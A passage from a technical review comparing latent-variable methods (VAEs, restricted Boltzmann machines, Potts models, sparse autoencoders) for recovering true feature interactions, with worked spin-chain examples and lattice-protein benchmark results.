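*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the threshold to nonlinear decoders. It predicts total collapse once σ² exceeds the largest variance in any direction, and its tests on eight-dimensional Gaussian data match this. But the argument concerns when the collapsed solution becomes stable, and a better solution can exist elsewhere. For example, a variable that is 100 once in 100,000 data points and otherwise 0 has a variance of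 only 0.1, so the criterion predicts collapse at σ² = 1. Yet a decoder that maps a remote region of the latent space to 100 raises the bound by about 0.05 per data point above that of the collapsed solution. This matters for sparse features, which can be strong when they occur but still contribute little variance.

Collapse is not necessarily a failure either. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) describes a model with two latents, fitted to data that vary in only one direction. One of the best possible fits uses one latent to represent that direction and leaves the other unused.

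Linear VAEs settle the rotation problem, but this doesn't help find interactions. Their encoder treats the latents as independent given x, which is correct only if the decoder's weight vectors are perpendicular. Lucas and colleagues prove that the best solution therefore has the principal components as its weight vectors. With two latents and a learned σ², the model reproduces the spin chain's covariance exactly and correctly implies no coupling between the ends. But its second weight vector is proportional to (1, 0, −1), so the feature combines the two ends, which don't interact.

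When Tubiana and colleagues trained VAEs with sparse weights and 100 latents on lattice proteins, only about 20 latents were connected to the sequence. More latents or a different optimiser did not help. They suspect the prior is the cause, because the latents inferred from sequences were correlated and non-Gaussian, and the KL term penalises both properties.

### The restricted Boltzmann machine

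A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) does not specify a distribution for its latents in advance. It defines a joint law for the visible variables v and the hidden units h:

P(v, h) = (1/Z) exp(Σ gᵢ(vᵢ) + Σ wᵢμ vᵢ hμ − Σ Uμ(hμ)).

The fields gᵢ make particular values of each visible variable more or less likely, the weights wᵢμ connect visible variables to hidden units, and each potential Uμ determines which values hidden unit μ tends to take. Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. For proteins, every site has a separate weight for each amino acid. "Restricted" means that the model has no direct connections between two visible variables or between two hidden units.

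Because of that restriction, the hidden units are independent once v is known. Each receives an input Iμ = Σ wᵢμ vᵢ and follows the distribution

P(hμ | v) ∝ exp(−Uμ(hμ) + hμ Iμ).

The visible variables are likewise independent once h is known. One can therefore sample from the machine by alternately drawing all the hidden units given v and all the visible variables given h, until the distribution of the samples converges to the joint distribution.

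Summing or integrating over the hidden units leaves a law for the visible variables alone:

P(v) = (1/Z) exp(Σ gᵢ(vᵢ) + Σ Γμ(Iμ)), with Γμ(I) = log ∫ exp(−Uμ(h) + hI) dh.

This law generally contains interactions between visible variables, even though the machine has no connections between them. The interactions come from Γ, because a curved function of a sum such as w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ cannot be split into a function of v₁ plus a function of v₂.

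In the same formula, the fields can account for variation at a single site. If a hidden unit had weights only on site 24, its Γ would depend only on the amino acid at that site. The field g₂₄ could represent the same dependence, so the unit would be redundant. Tubiana and colleagues found no such unit in their trained machines. The fields thus have the role that private noise has in factor analysis, and the hidden units can describe dependence between sites.

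### Quadratic units and the rotation problem

Suppose U(h) = γh²/2. Completing the square in the integral gives Γ(I) = I²/(2γ) plus a constant. When we expand I² = (Σ wᵢμ vᵢ)², each pair of visible variables appears twice, so the law for v contains the terms Jᵢⱼ vᵢ vⱼ with

Jᵢⱼ = (1/γ) Σμ wᵢμ wⱼμ.

A machine with quadratic units is therefore a purely pairwise model, known in physics as a Hopfield model. *The unbearable lightness of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (di Sarra, Bravi and Roudi, 2025) notes that N − 1 such units are enough to produce any pairwise distribution over N binary variables.

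For the spin chain, that means two hidden units. With γ = 1, one choice of weights is (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which gives J₁₂ = J₂₃ = 1 and J₁₃ = 0. Each hidden unit corresponds to one bond, so the weight vectors are easy to interpret. But the weights affect the distribution only through the sums above, which don't change when the hidden units are rotated into one another. A rotation by 45° gives weights of (0.71, 1.41, 0.71) and (0.71, 0, −0.71). These produce the same couplings, including J₁₃ = 0, yet the second vector is PCA's misleading second component. A quadratic machine can therefore recover every interaction in the chain without determining a unique set of features.

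### One hidden unit per bond

Other potentials remove this freedom. Let each hidden unit be +1 or −1, with no preference between the two, as in *Thermodynamics of the Ising model encoded in restricted Boltzmann machines* (2022). Then Γ(I) = ln(2 cosh I). Connect one unit to s1 and s2 with weight w each. If the spins agree, its input is ±2w and it contributes ln(2 cosh 2w) to the log-probability. If they disagree, the input is zero and it contributes ln 2. A direct coupling J would contribute +J or −J, a difference of 2J, so the unit is equivalent to a coupling of

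J = ½ ln cosh 2w.

For J = 1 we need cosh 2w = e² ≈ 7.39, so w ≈ 1.34. A second unit with the same weights on s2 and s3 provides the other coupling. No unit connects to both s1 and s3, so J₁₃ is exactly zero, and the two units together reproduce every probability in the table. *Restricted Boltzmann Machines as Models of Interacting Variables* (2021) describes a method by Yoshioka and colleagues for the general problem of turning Ising models into machines with binary hidden units.

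If we rotate the two weight vectors by 45°, as before, the probability of all three spins pointing up falls from 0.39 to 0.24. The rotated machine defines a different probability distribution, so we could rule it out with enough data.

When s1 and s2 agree, the hidden unit connected to them takes their sign with probability 0.995. When they disagree, it is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The hidden units therefore differ from the products s1 s2 and s2 s3 that appear in the law. The two units have a correlation of 0.76 because both connect to s2. Unlike ICA and the standard VAE, an RBM does not assume that its latents are independent, and Tubiana and colleagues count this flexibility among its main advantages.

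Removing the rotation problem does not make the features unique. A single ±1 unit with weights (1, 4, 1) gives very nearly the same distribution. Its large weight on s2 makes it copy s2 almost perfectly and pass that value on to s1 and s3. The resulting coupling between s1 and s3 is only 0.004, and increasing the middle weight can make it arbitrarily small. Factor analysis found this same solution, with one common cause in place of two bonds. Reading the weight vector as a group of interacting spins would wrongly link s1 to s3, while the log-ratio formula correctly gives almost no coupling between them.

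We can choose between the two by preferring sparse weights. Tubiana and colleagues use a penalty that squares each hidden unit's total absolute weight and sums the squares over all units. This sum is 14.5 for the two-bond machine and 36 for the single unit, so the penalty favours the two-bond machine. The researchers report that many different machines predict held-out protein sequences about equally well, so they use the penalty to select one whose weights are easy to relate to the interactions.

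### Higher-order interactions

A ±1 unit connected to more than two spins produces more than pairwise couplings. If it has weights of 1.34 on each of four spins, every pair gets a coupling of 0.59, and the product of all four spins gets a coupling of −0.41. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) explains this with cumulants, the series of numbers that begins with a distribution's mean and variance. The nth cumulant of a hidden unit's distribution controls the interactions among n visible variables. A Gaussian's cumulants beyond the second are all zero, so quadratic units produce only pairwise interactions. According to di Sarra, Bravi and Roudi, no other units guarantee this for all weights. With other units, sparse weights help limit higher-order interactions, since a unit connected to two variables cannot create an interaction among three.

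Whether a machine can learn strong higher-order interactions depends on the type of unit. di Sarra and Roudi (2026), in *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, drew machines with random Gaussian weights and worked out the interactions they imply for 0/1 variables. With binary units or rectified linear units (ReLU, which cannot be negative), interactions nearly always weakened as their order rose. The exception was a unit that takes values 0, 1, 2 and so on, with a mean that grows exponentially with its input. Such a unit gives the variables it connects to an interaction proportional to

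(e^w₁ − 1)(e^w₂ − 1)…(e^wₛ − 1),

so each additional variable makes the interaction stronger if its weight exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69. di Sarra and Roudi conclude that laws dominated by higher-order interactions are hard to learn with the other common units. A machine can represent almost any law if it has enough hidden units, but training may not find the right weights.

There is also some ambiguity in what counts as a pairwise interaction. Suppose three spins have a law with the single term s1 s2 s3. If we code the same spins as 0 and 1, by writing s = 2v − 1, the term becomes

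8v₁v₂v₃ − 4v₁v₂ − 4v₂v₃ − 4v₁v₃ + 2v₁ + 2v₂ + 2v₃ − 1.

The probabilities are unchanged, but now every pair has a coupling of −4. Physicists call this gauge freedom, and it means we have to fix a convention before comparing couplings with the true ones. Decelle and colleagues use the zero-sum convention, in which the couplings at a site sum to zero over its possible states. This keeps the couplings small and assigns as much as possible to the fields. It also gave them better results than setting one state's couplings to zero, as the 0/1 coding does. In a test on a ring of 51 three-state spins, where the law contained both pairwise and three-spin terms, they recovered both kinds from an RBM trained on 100,000 samples.

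### Training and its cost

Training an RBM means maximising the average log-likelihood of the data. For the weight between a visible variable vᵢ and a hidden unit hμ, the gradient is

⟨vᵢ hμ⟩ over the data − ⟨vᵢ hμ⟩ over the model.

The first average uses visible values from the data and the mean of hμ given those values. The second uses visible and hidden values from the model's own distribution. Training strengthens a connection if the two variables occur together more often in the data than in the model, and stops when the averages match.

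The data term is closely related to ICA. For ±1 hidden units, the mean of hμ is tanh(Iμ), so this term has the same form as E[x g(w·x)] in FastICA with g = tanh. FastICA keeps its components distinct by requiring them to be uncorrelated. In the RBM, as Tubiana and colleagues point out, the model term instead prevents the weights from all becoming the same or growing without limit.

The model term also takes the most computation. Three spins have eight configurations, but a lattice protein has 20²⁷, or about 10³⁵, possible sequences. Training therefore estimates the average by sampling back and forth between the layers, which can be slow. In the two-bond machine, if all three spins are up, both hidden units will almost certainly be +1, and the middle spin will then stay up with probability 0.995. A sampler that starts there and redraws both layers each round needs about 30 rounds on average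 to reach the equally likely state with all spins down. Stronger couplings would increase that number.

Contrastive divergence, a common shortcut, starts each chain at a data point and runs only a few steps. di Sarra, Bravi and Roudi warn that it can produce a machine with high likelihood that still generates poor samples, because the chains have not converged. Decelle, Furtlehner and colleagues (2024) developed a mapping from RBMs to Ising couplings of every order. According to a referee's report published by SciPost (2023), the mapping inferred interactions less accurately for machines trained with unconverged chains, although reasonable couplings appeared early in training.

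Unlike RBMs, VAEs generate a sample in a single pass, but the distribution of their latents given a data point has no simple form, so the encoder must approximate it. In an RBM, that distribution is easy to compute exactly.

### Prototypes, intricate codes and parts

How easy a trained RBM is to interpret depends on how many hidden units respond to each data point. *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Tubiana and Monasson, 2016) studied large RBMs with random weights and found three regimes. The later work on lattice proteins explains these regimes by how hidden units affect each other through shared visible variables.

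| Regime | Response to a data point | What a weight vector resembles | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About one unit strongly active | A whole typical data point | Units excite themselves and strongly inhibit each other |
| Intricate | Most units weakly active | Nothing simple | Mutual inhibition dominates |
| Compositional | Many units strongly active, but a small share of the total | A reusable part | Units excite themselves and barely inhibit each other |

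The compositional regime is the useful one for recovering features. In the random machines, this regime required sparse weights, since hidden units that share few visible variables interfere little with each other. It also required large values for the nonzero weights, suitable fields, and hidden units with a threshold that suppresses weak inputs. The number of strongly active hidden units grows roughly as 1/p, where p is the fraction of nonzero weights.

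Training on real data can produce representations with only a few strongly active units, even without a sparsity penalty. Tubiana and Monasson trained a restricted Boltzmann machine with 400 ReLU units on images of handwritten digits. In a typical generated digit, about 20 units were strongly active and about 240 were silent, and the weight vectors looked like short pen strokes. With lattice proteins, however, Tubiana and colleagues obtained intricate representations until they penalised the weights.

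That contrast raises the question of whether the parts found with a penalty are present in the data or are produced by the penalty. Tubiana and colleagues propose checking how much the penalty lowers the likelihood. If data points cluster around a few prototypes, forcing the weights to be sparse should noticeably worsen the fit. For the lattice proteins, the likelihood of held-out sequences fell only slightly as the penalty increased, up to a point where it dropped sharply. They take the small initial decrease as evidence that the proteins are made of parts, and recommend a penalty just before the sharp drop. This is a sensible check, but it shows only that a sparse description is adequate, and other descriptions might be equally good.

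The patterns a machine learns also depend on its number of hidden units. With a single unit, the machine learned a pattern of charges spread over the whole protein, much like the first principal component. With more units, the patterns became narrower, and at around 100 units many covered just two sites. Further units mostly duplicated existing ones.

### Potts models

If couplings are all one wants, hidden units are unnecessary. A Potts model is an Ising model whose variables can have more than two states, and it includes the couplings directly:

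log P(v) = Σ gᵢ(vᵢ) + Σ Jᵢⱼ(vᵢ, vⱼ) − log Z,

where the second sum runs over all pairs. Weigt, White and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their protein sequences, an approach known as direct coupling analysis. Bisardi, Di Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Protein Evolution with Generative Models*, list several ways to fit it. Mean-field and pseudolikelihood methods avoid computing Z and can be good at finding contacts, but Bisardi and colleagues consider them unsuitable for simulating evolution, which requires a model trained to generate realistic sequences. Boltzmann machine learning does train for this, by the same comparison of data and model averages as an RBM, and has the same sampling cost.

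A pairwise model is ideal for the spin chain because it has one parameter for each possible interaction, and with enough data it estimates these as 1, 1 and 0. For the lattice proteins, the pairwise model is a Potts model and needs 140,400 couplings, one for each of the 400 pairs of amino acids at each of the 351 pairs of sites. An RBM with 100 hidden units has 54,000 weights and can also represent interactions among three or more sites, which the Potts model has to leave out or approximate with pairs.

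The Potts model does not provide features. Tubiana and colleagues remark that it is hard to tell from a table of couplings whether the data form clusters or have collective modes. One could try to get features by factorising the couplings into weight vectors, as in Jᵢⱼ = (1/γ) Σ wᵢμ wⱼμ, but this is the quadratic RBM again, and any rotation of the weight vectors gives the same couplings.

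## Is a sparse autoencoder already a latent-variable model?

The loss of a sparse autoencoder is a reconstruction error plus a penalty, with no explicit probabilities. When the penalty is L1, minimising this loss is the same as finding the most probable latents in a simple probabilistic model. In this sense a sparse autoencoder is already a latent-variable model, although its training leaves out much of what such a model could represent.

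### The L1 loss as a most probable code

Suppose that each data point arises as

x = b + z1 d1 + … + zm dm + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every coordinate. The latents are independent, and each has an exponential distribution, with density β exp(−βz) for z ≥ 0. By Bayes' rule, the density of a code z given x is proportional to the density of the noise times the density of the latents. Its negative logarithm is

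|x − x̂|²/(2σ²) + β(z1 + … + zm) + constant.

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the L1 loss, |x − x̂|² + λ(z1 + … + zm), with λ = 2σ²β. The code that minimises it is therefore the most probable code, or maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. A large λ corresponds to noisy data or to latents that are usually small.

With one latent, the solution is a short formula. Let d have length 1, and let p = d·(x − b) be the projection of the data point onto d. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on z, the loss is then (p − z)² + λz, as in the earlier example of L1 shrinkage, and its minimum over z ≥ 0 is at

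z = max(0, p − λ/2) = max(0, p − σ²β).

This is the projection minus a constant, with negative values set to zero. A ReLU encoder with weights d and a suitable bias computes the same function. With σ = 0.5 and β = 2, the constant is 0.5, so a projection of 2 gives a latent of 1.5 and a projection of 0.3 gives zero.

With several latents, the formula still holds for each one, but p becomes the projection of what the other latents leave unexplained. If the directions are perpendicular, the other latents don't affect this projection, and a ReLU encoder still finds the most probable code in one step. In superposition, some directions are not perpendicular, so the most probable value of one latent can depend on the others.

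### A topic model with the same loss

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2026) derive the L1 loss from a more detailed account of how data arise. Their data are embeddings, vectors a neural network computes to represent a whole text or image. They adapt latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard model in which each document mixes several topics and each word comes from one of them. In their continuous topic model, a document has topic proportions θ and a random number of contributions. For each contribution, a topic is drawn with the probabilities in θ. The contribution is a vector of random strength, close to that topic's direction. The embedding is the sum of these vectors plus Gaussian noise.

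Girrbach and Akata derive the L1 loss from this model by assuming that there are very many contributions, each tiny, that all contributions to a topic point in exactly the same direction, and that the total strengths of the topics are independent given θ. The latent for topic k is then s θk, where s is the total strength of the document. With suitable parameters, the most probable s and θ minimise the L1 loss. For TopK and BatchTopK, they replace the assumption of many tiny contributions with a hard limit on the number of active topics.

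This derivation is less rigorous than the one with independent exponential latents. One step assumes that κ, a parameter for overall activity, is large, so that the strengths a document receives match its proportions θ, but the last step sets κ = 1. The result also depends on describing the code by s and θ, because the most probable value can change with the choice of coordinates. Describing the same model by the K latents directly adds a term proportional to (K − 1) ln s to the penalty. The exponential model has neither problem, so the probabilistic reading of the L1 loss does not depend on the topic model.

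Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are themes that combine to make up an embedding, more than mechanisms for steering a network. This would help explain why attempts to steer language models with single features have often disappointed. But the derivation doesn't establish this conclusion, because an embedding in the model is a sum of directions with varying strengths, and that could be just as true if each direction were a mechanism.

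Their practical results are good. They trained autoencoders with 3,072 latents on document embeddings, fitted a distribution over words to each latent, and merged similar latents into topics. To test coherence, they gave a language model five of a topic's top 20 words and one word from another topic, and asked it to pick out the word that didn't belong. Random guessing would succeed 17% of the time. On five text datasets with 50 topics, the language model succeeded 54% of the time for the autoencoder's topics and 45% for those of the best of eight other topic models. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%. On images, the two methods were almost equal at 50 topics, but at 500 the autoencoder scored 37% and the other method 31%. The autoencoder's topics were less varied than those of some other models. High coherence means that the words in a topic belong together, which helps in exploring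 a dataset, but it is not evidence that the documents were generated from those topics.

### What a single best code leaves out

Keeping only the most probable code discards uncertainty about the latents. In the one-latent example, a projection of 0.3 gave a latent of zero, but zero is only the peak of the latent's distribution given x. That distribution is a Gaussian with mean −0.2 and standard deviation 0.5, restricted to positive values. Its average is 0.33, and the latent has a 23% chance of exceeding 0.5. An exponential variable is almost never exactly zero, so under this model every feature is present in every data point. The codes contain zeros, which make them easy to read, because only the peak is kept.

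Training also drops the normalising constants. A latent-variable model is normally trained to maximise p(x), which averages over all possible codes, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses one code per data point. This is partly why the autoencoder needs constraints set by hand. The full negative log-density of one latent is βz − ln β. Without the term −ln β, the best β would always be zero, so the user has to choose the penalty. The user also has to fix the length of the directions, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening them and shrinking the latents. Maximising p(x) would discourage very long directions, because they would spread the model's predictions over too wide a range and make the observed data less likely.

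Finally, the model has no learned dependence between latents. This matters in the spin chain, where the best L1 dictionary had one latent for each of the eight configurations. The corresponding probabilistic model generates data by drawing eight independent exponential latents and adding up their directions. Every latent has the same β, so all eight configurations contribute equally, and their effects on the correlations cancel. The model therefore implies zero correlation between every pair of spins, although all three are strongly correlated in the chain. The latents that the encoder computes from real data reflect which configurations are common, but the model has no parameters for storing that information.

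The implied prior is also independent across data points. *Priors in Time* (2025) proves that the sparsity constraints of ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders are sums over tokens. They therefore correspond to a prior in which latents are independent from one token to the next. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about image patches. Shuffling the patches leaves the loss unchanged, even though a patch's activations can be partly predicted from its neighbours'.

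Mencattini and colleagues built an autoencoder whose prior favours similar latents in neighbouring patches, with a separate component for local detail. It recovered planted concepts better than the standard version in 288 of 300 synthetic settings, but reconstructed real images somewhat less accurately. Changing the prior can therefore change which features a method finds. But this prior links each feature only to itself in nearby patches, and the links are fixed in advance, so it has no learned couplings between different features.

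### What an encoder can detect

The choice of encoder adds further assumptions. In the one-latent formula, the latent is on when p exceeds a constant, so its active region lies on one side of a plane. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out such regions for several designs and describes an encoder as a linear map followed by a projection onto a set of allowed codes. ReLU allows any code without negative entries, and TopK also requires that at most k entries be nonzero.

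A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a plane. A single latent can therefore isolate a concept only if a plane separates that concept from all the others. In TopK, only the k largest latents stay active, so whether one is active depends on the rest. Each latent's active region is a union of pyramid-like shapes, which suits concepts that differ in angle. The fixed k is a drawback if some concepts need more dimensions than others.

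Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters, each standing for a concept. In a two-dimensional dataset, no straight line separated the clusters near the origin from the rest. ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but at most 0.5 on one that no line could. Another dataset had five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

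They also designed an alternative, SpaDE, which measures the distances from a data point to learned prototypes and converts them into latents that sum to 1, many of them exactly zero. Its best latents reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster. But SpaDE assumes that distance separates the concepts, which is true of the artificial clusters. Hindupur and colleagues studied only mutually exclusive concepts, while superposition involves features that can occur together. Latents that sum to 1 also look more like cluster memberships in a mixture model than like the independent strengths behind the L1 loss.

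### One pass or a search for each input

Even if the probabilistic model is right, the encoder may not find the most probable code. For example, suppose the encoder's weights are the directions of the three features in a plane at angles of 120°. If only feature 1 is on, the encoder computes 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU turns this into the correct code (1, 0, 0). If features 1 and 2 are both on, it computes ½, ½ and −1, so both latents have half their true strength.

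No other weights solve the problem. Latent 1 must equal 1 when feature 1 is on, whether alone or with feature 2 or feature 3. Its weight vector must therefore be perpendicular to both d2 and d3, but in a plane only the zero vector is perpendicular to both. Sparse coding avoids this by searching for each data point's code separately. With a small penalty, it finds almost exactly (1, 1, 0).

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version of this. If there are more features than dimensions, and at least two can be on together, an encoder with one linear layer and one nonlinearity cannot recover every sparse code. This holds even when compressed sensing theory, which studies how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees that recovery is possible. O'Neill and colleagues call this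 shortfall of amortised inference the amortisation gap. The theorem concerns the worst case, so, as they point out, it is compatible with earlier proofs that such an encoder can succeed on most randomly drawn codes if it starts close to the right dictionary.

They also measured the gap, using 16 features in eight dimensions with three active at a time, and scored the latents by their correlation with the true values. Even when they trained the encoders directly on the true latents, a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder. When they supplied the true dictionary instead, searching for each code scored highest. When the methods had to learn everything, sparse coding recovered the latents over 10% better than the autoencoder, and the directions about 10% better.

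More accurate inference does not necessarily make features easier to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on GPT-2 activations and had another language model explain the features, then predict from each explanation where the feature would be active. The median F1 was about 0.6 for features from both the standard autoencoder and sparse coding, and 0.83 for features from an encoder with a hidden layer. They say they had not optimised their sparse coding for this scale, so its score may be too low.

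Later experiments suggest that more of the error comes from the dictionary. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested how well autoencoders handle new combinations of familiar features. For instance, the training data might pair feature 1 with 2 and feature 2 with 3, while the test data pairs 1 with 3. When they kept a trained autoencoder's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a search, recovery hardly improved, even if the search started from the encoder's output. With the true dictionary, the same kind of search let a classifier detect a feature in new combinations with about 97% accuracy, on problems with 50 to 10,000 features.

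Using a search throughout training does not fully solve the problem. In their experiments, sparse coding learned good dictionaries for up to about 500 features, but with 5,000 features its directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. In a smaller problem with 100 features, more data helped sparse coding a great deal, and 1,000 examples were enough for nearly perfect recovery, but the autoencoders did not catch up when given more data.

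Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, ran an experiment that reconciles these findings. They trained ReLU autoencoders on artificial activations with 768 dimensions, and then searched for better latents without changing the learned dictionaries:

| True features | Similarity of learned and true directions | Correlation with true latents: encoder | Correlation with true latents: search |
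|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Searching for better latents removes most of the remaining error when the dictionary is nearly right, because that error comes from the encoder, but it helps little when the dictionary is wrong. Training also uses the encoder's latents to update the dictionary, and Choi and colleagues suspect that poor latents lead to poor directions. Their method searches for each input's latents during training, as plain sparse coding does, but it also corrects the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty and discourages directions that are active together from becoming too similar. It recovered both the dictionary and the latents almost perfectly in all 16 of their synthetic settings, including those with 12,288 features. Plain sparse coding had trouble with large dictionaries,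 so the two additions are probably important.

Even with the correct dictionary, an autoencoder could reconstruct the data perfectly and return the wrong latents. In the 120° example, the three directions sum to zero, so the latent codes (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) produce the same data point. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* (Fumero, 2026, ICLR workshop) analyses the general problem and derives an upper bound on the error, which depends on how similar the directions are and how sparse the latents are. It also derives a lower bound, which shows that some error comes from instability between the encoder and the decoder. The paper proposes a penalty that encourages self-consistent latents, which improved recovery on both synthetic and real data.

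Searching for a sparse code for each input also has limits. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that these codes are generally not unique unless the dictionary meets some condition, such as low similarity between its directions. Researchers have a poor understanding of whether the dictionaries that autoencoders learn from language models meet such a condition.

### Variational sparse autoencoders

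One could also restore the missing uncertainty by combining a sparse autoencoder with a VAE. However, an ordinary VAE tends to use the same latents for every data point. When a data point doesn't need a latent, the encoder returns the prior for it, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the decoder receives pure noise. The decoder can remove this noise by giving the latent zero weight, but then no other data point can use that latent.

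*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes a small change to the variational autoencoder so that different data points can use different latents, as in a sparse autoencoder. The resulting model, VAEase, multiplies each sampled latent z by 1 − s, where s is the standard deviation that the encoder returns for that data point. The decoder therefore receives zero instead of noise when s is 1, and an almost unchanged latent when s is close to 0.

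Lu and colleagues prove that, for data lying on several surfaces of different dimensions, the best solution uses as many latents on each surface as the surface has dimensions. The result requires enough latents in total and holds as the decoder variance approaches zero. They also show, in a simplified case where the directions are known and perpendicular, that the VAEase loss for a single data point has one minimum, apart from changes of sign. The loss of a comparable sparse autoencoder can have 2^d local minima, where d is the number of dimensions.

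The table gives results for artificial data on three four-dimensional subspaces, where the correct numbers of active latents are 4, 4 and 4, and for activations from a small Pythia language model:

| Method | Active latents on the three subspaces | Average active latents, Pythia | Reconstruction error, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 autoencoder | 10, 11, 8 | 38.2 | 46.2 |
| TopK | 10, 10, 7 | 30.0 | 45.1 |
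| VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 87.9 | 48.0 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 22.5 | 39.5 |

On Pythia, VAEase had the lowest error with the fewest latents, a clear gain in compression. But finding the right number of latents is easier than finding the right features. If the data within a subspace are Gaussian, for example, the rotation problem of factor analysis remains. VAEase also keeps the independent Gaussian prior, so it cannot learn dependence between latents. Because the decoder now uses s, which the encoder computed from x, the loss is no longer a bound on the probability of x. Lu and colleagues say they are borrowing parts of the VAE for sparse coding, not building a generative model.

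Other hybrids have done worse. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) studied a version that adds Gaussian noise to the latents and then keeps the k largest. On activations from a one-layer language model, explained variance fell from 0.90 without noise to 0.33 with it. Removing the KL term recovered only 4% of the drop, so the noise was responsible for nearly all of it. The kth and (k+1)th largest latents are usually so close in value that a little noise changes which ones TopK keeps. When Baker and Li ran the same token through the model twice, the two sets of selected latents overlapped only slightly more than random sets would.

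Public implementations avoid this by fixing the standard deviation at 1 and not sampling. The KL term then reduces to half the sum of the squared latent means. After matching five implementation details, Baker and Li could not distinguish such a model from an ordinary TopK autoencoder with a penalty on squared latents.

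## Which methods find the true interactions when these are known?

In the lattice-protein test, the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) was the only method that returned many localised features and got nearly all of them right. Tubiana and colleagues could check the features because they had generated the 36,000 protein sequences and knew which 28 pairs of sites touch in the chosen fold.

### The lattice-protein comparison

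Every method had 100 latents. For sparse PCA, the autoencoders and the variational autoencoders (VAEs), the researchers adjusted a penalty on the weights until a typical feature was about as sparse as in the RBM. PCA, ICA and sparse dictionaries had no weight penalty and mostly used the default settings of a standard software library.

To decide which sites a feature involves, the researchers added up the absolute weights at each site over the 20 amino acids and kept every site whose total was more than half of the largest. A feature with site totals of 4, 3 and 1 is therefore a pair feature. It is correct if its two sites touch in the folded protein.

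| Method | Correct pair features | Precision | Correct triplet features | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBM | 47 of 49 | 96% | 16 of 18 | 89% |
| Sparse VAE, linear encoder | 8 of 8 | 100% | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Sparse VAE, nonlinear encoder | 6 of 6 | 100% | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Noisy sparse autoencoder | 20 of 29 | 69% | 7 of 19 | 37% |
| Sparse PCA | 15 of 25 | 60% | 3 of 24 | 13% |

There are 351 pairs of sites, so a random pair would be in contact 8% of the time. All five methods did much better than that. Triplets are harder to find. *Learning protein constitutive motifs from sequence data* (Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson, 2018) gives examples for the same fold, in which a triplet consists of two contacts that share a site. Because of the cube's geometry, any fold has between 38 and 42 such triplets out of 2,925 possible ones, so a random triplet would be correct about 1.4% of the time.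 Even sparse PCA's 13% is well above that, although most of its triplets are wrong.

All eight pairs found by the VAE with a linear encoder were correct, but they can cover at most eight of the 28 contacts. Its five correct triplets could add at most ten more. Eight pairs is also a small sample. A method that was right 69% of the time, like the noisy autoencoder, would get all eight right about one time in 20. The RBM's 47 out of 49 is much harder to attribute to luck, even though its features are not independent of one another.

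At least 19 of the 47 units repeat a contact that another unit covers, so they are not independent. Some repeats are still informative. Two of the hidden units that Tubiana and colleagues describe focus on sites 3 and 26. One shows which site has the positive charge and which the negative, while the other separates charged pairs from pairs of water-repelling amino acids. The energy of a contact depends on both amino acids, so describing it takes a 20 × 20 table of numbers, which a single hidden unit may not be able to represent fully. By contrast, the extra units in larger machines were mostly plain copies.

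### Why the other methods chose the wrong sites

The table leaves out PCA, ICA and sparse dictionaries. The main features from PCA and ICA either spread over the whole protein or covered a single site, and sparse dictionaries gave similar features.

Sparse PCA and the sparse autoencoders found localised features, but often on sites that don't touch. Tubiana and colleagues attribute this to the need to compress the whole sequence. They found that replacing the autoencoder's squared error with cross-entropy, which is better suited to categories such as amino acids, made no significant difference. Adding noise to the input helped slightly.

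Noise should help because the network can restore a corrupted site only from other sites that carry information about it, and a site that varies independently has none. But the network can also learn to use indirect correlations as well as direct ones. In the three-spin chain, if s1 and s2 are both corrupted, s3 is the best remaining clue to s1, even though s1 and s3 do not interact.

VAEs avoid the compression problem because their decoder is random and can leave variation at a single site to chance. Their features looked much like the RBM's, but only about 20 latents were connected to the sequence. Exact calculations showed that new sequences generated by the VAE would fold into the chosen shape less reliably than those generated by the RBM. The VAE's sequences were also less diverse, so it had learned less of the law governing the sequences.

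Tubiana and colleagues conclude that three properties matter: sparse weights, a random mapping between data and latents, and a latent distribution learned from the data. The results fit this explanation, but it is hard to tell how much each property contributes, because the methods differ in several ways at once and nobody removed the properties from the RBM one at a time.

### The shuffled-data control

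A method might also report features that reflect only the frequencies of amino acids at individual sites. To test for this, Tubiana and colleagues shuffled the amino acids at each site independently across all the sequences. The shuffled data have the same frequencies as the original but no real correlations between sites. A good method should find nothing in them, or only weak features that each cover one site.

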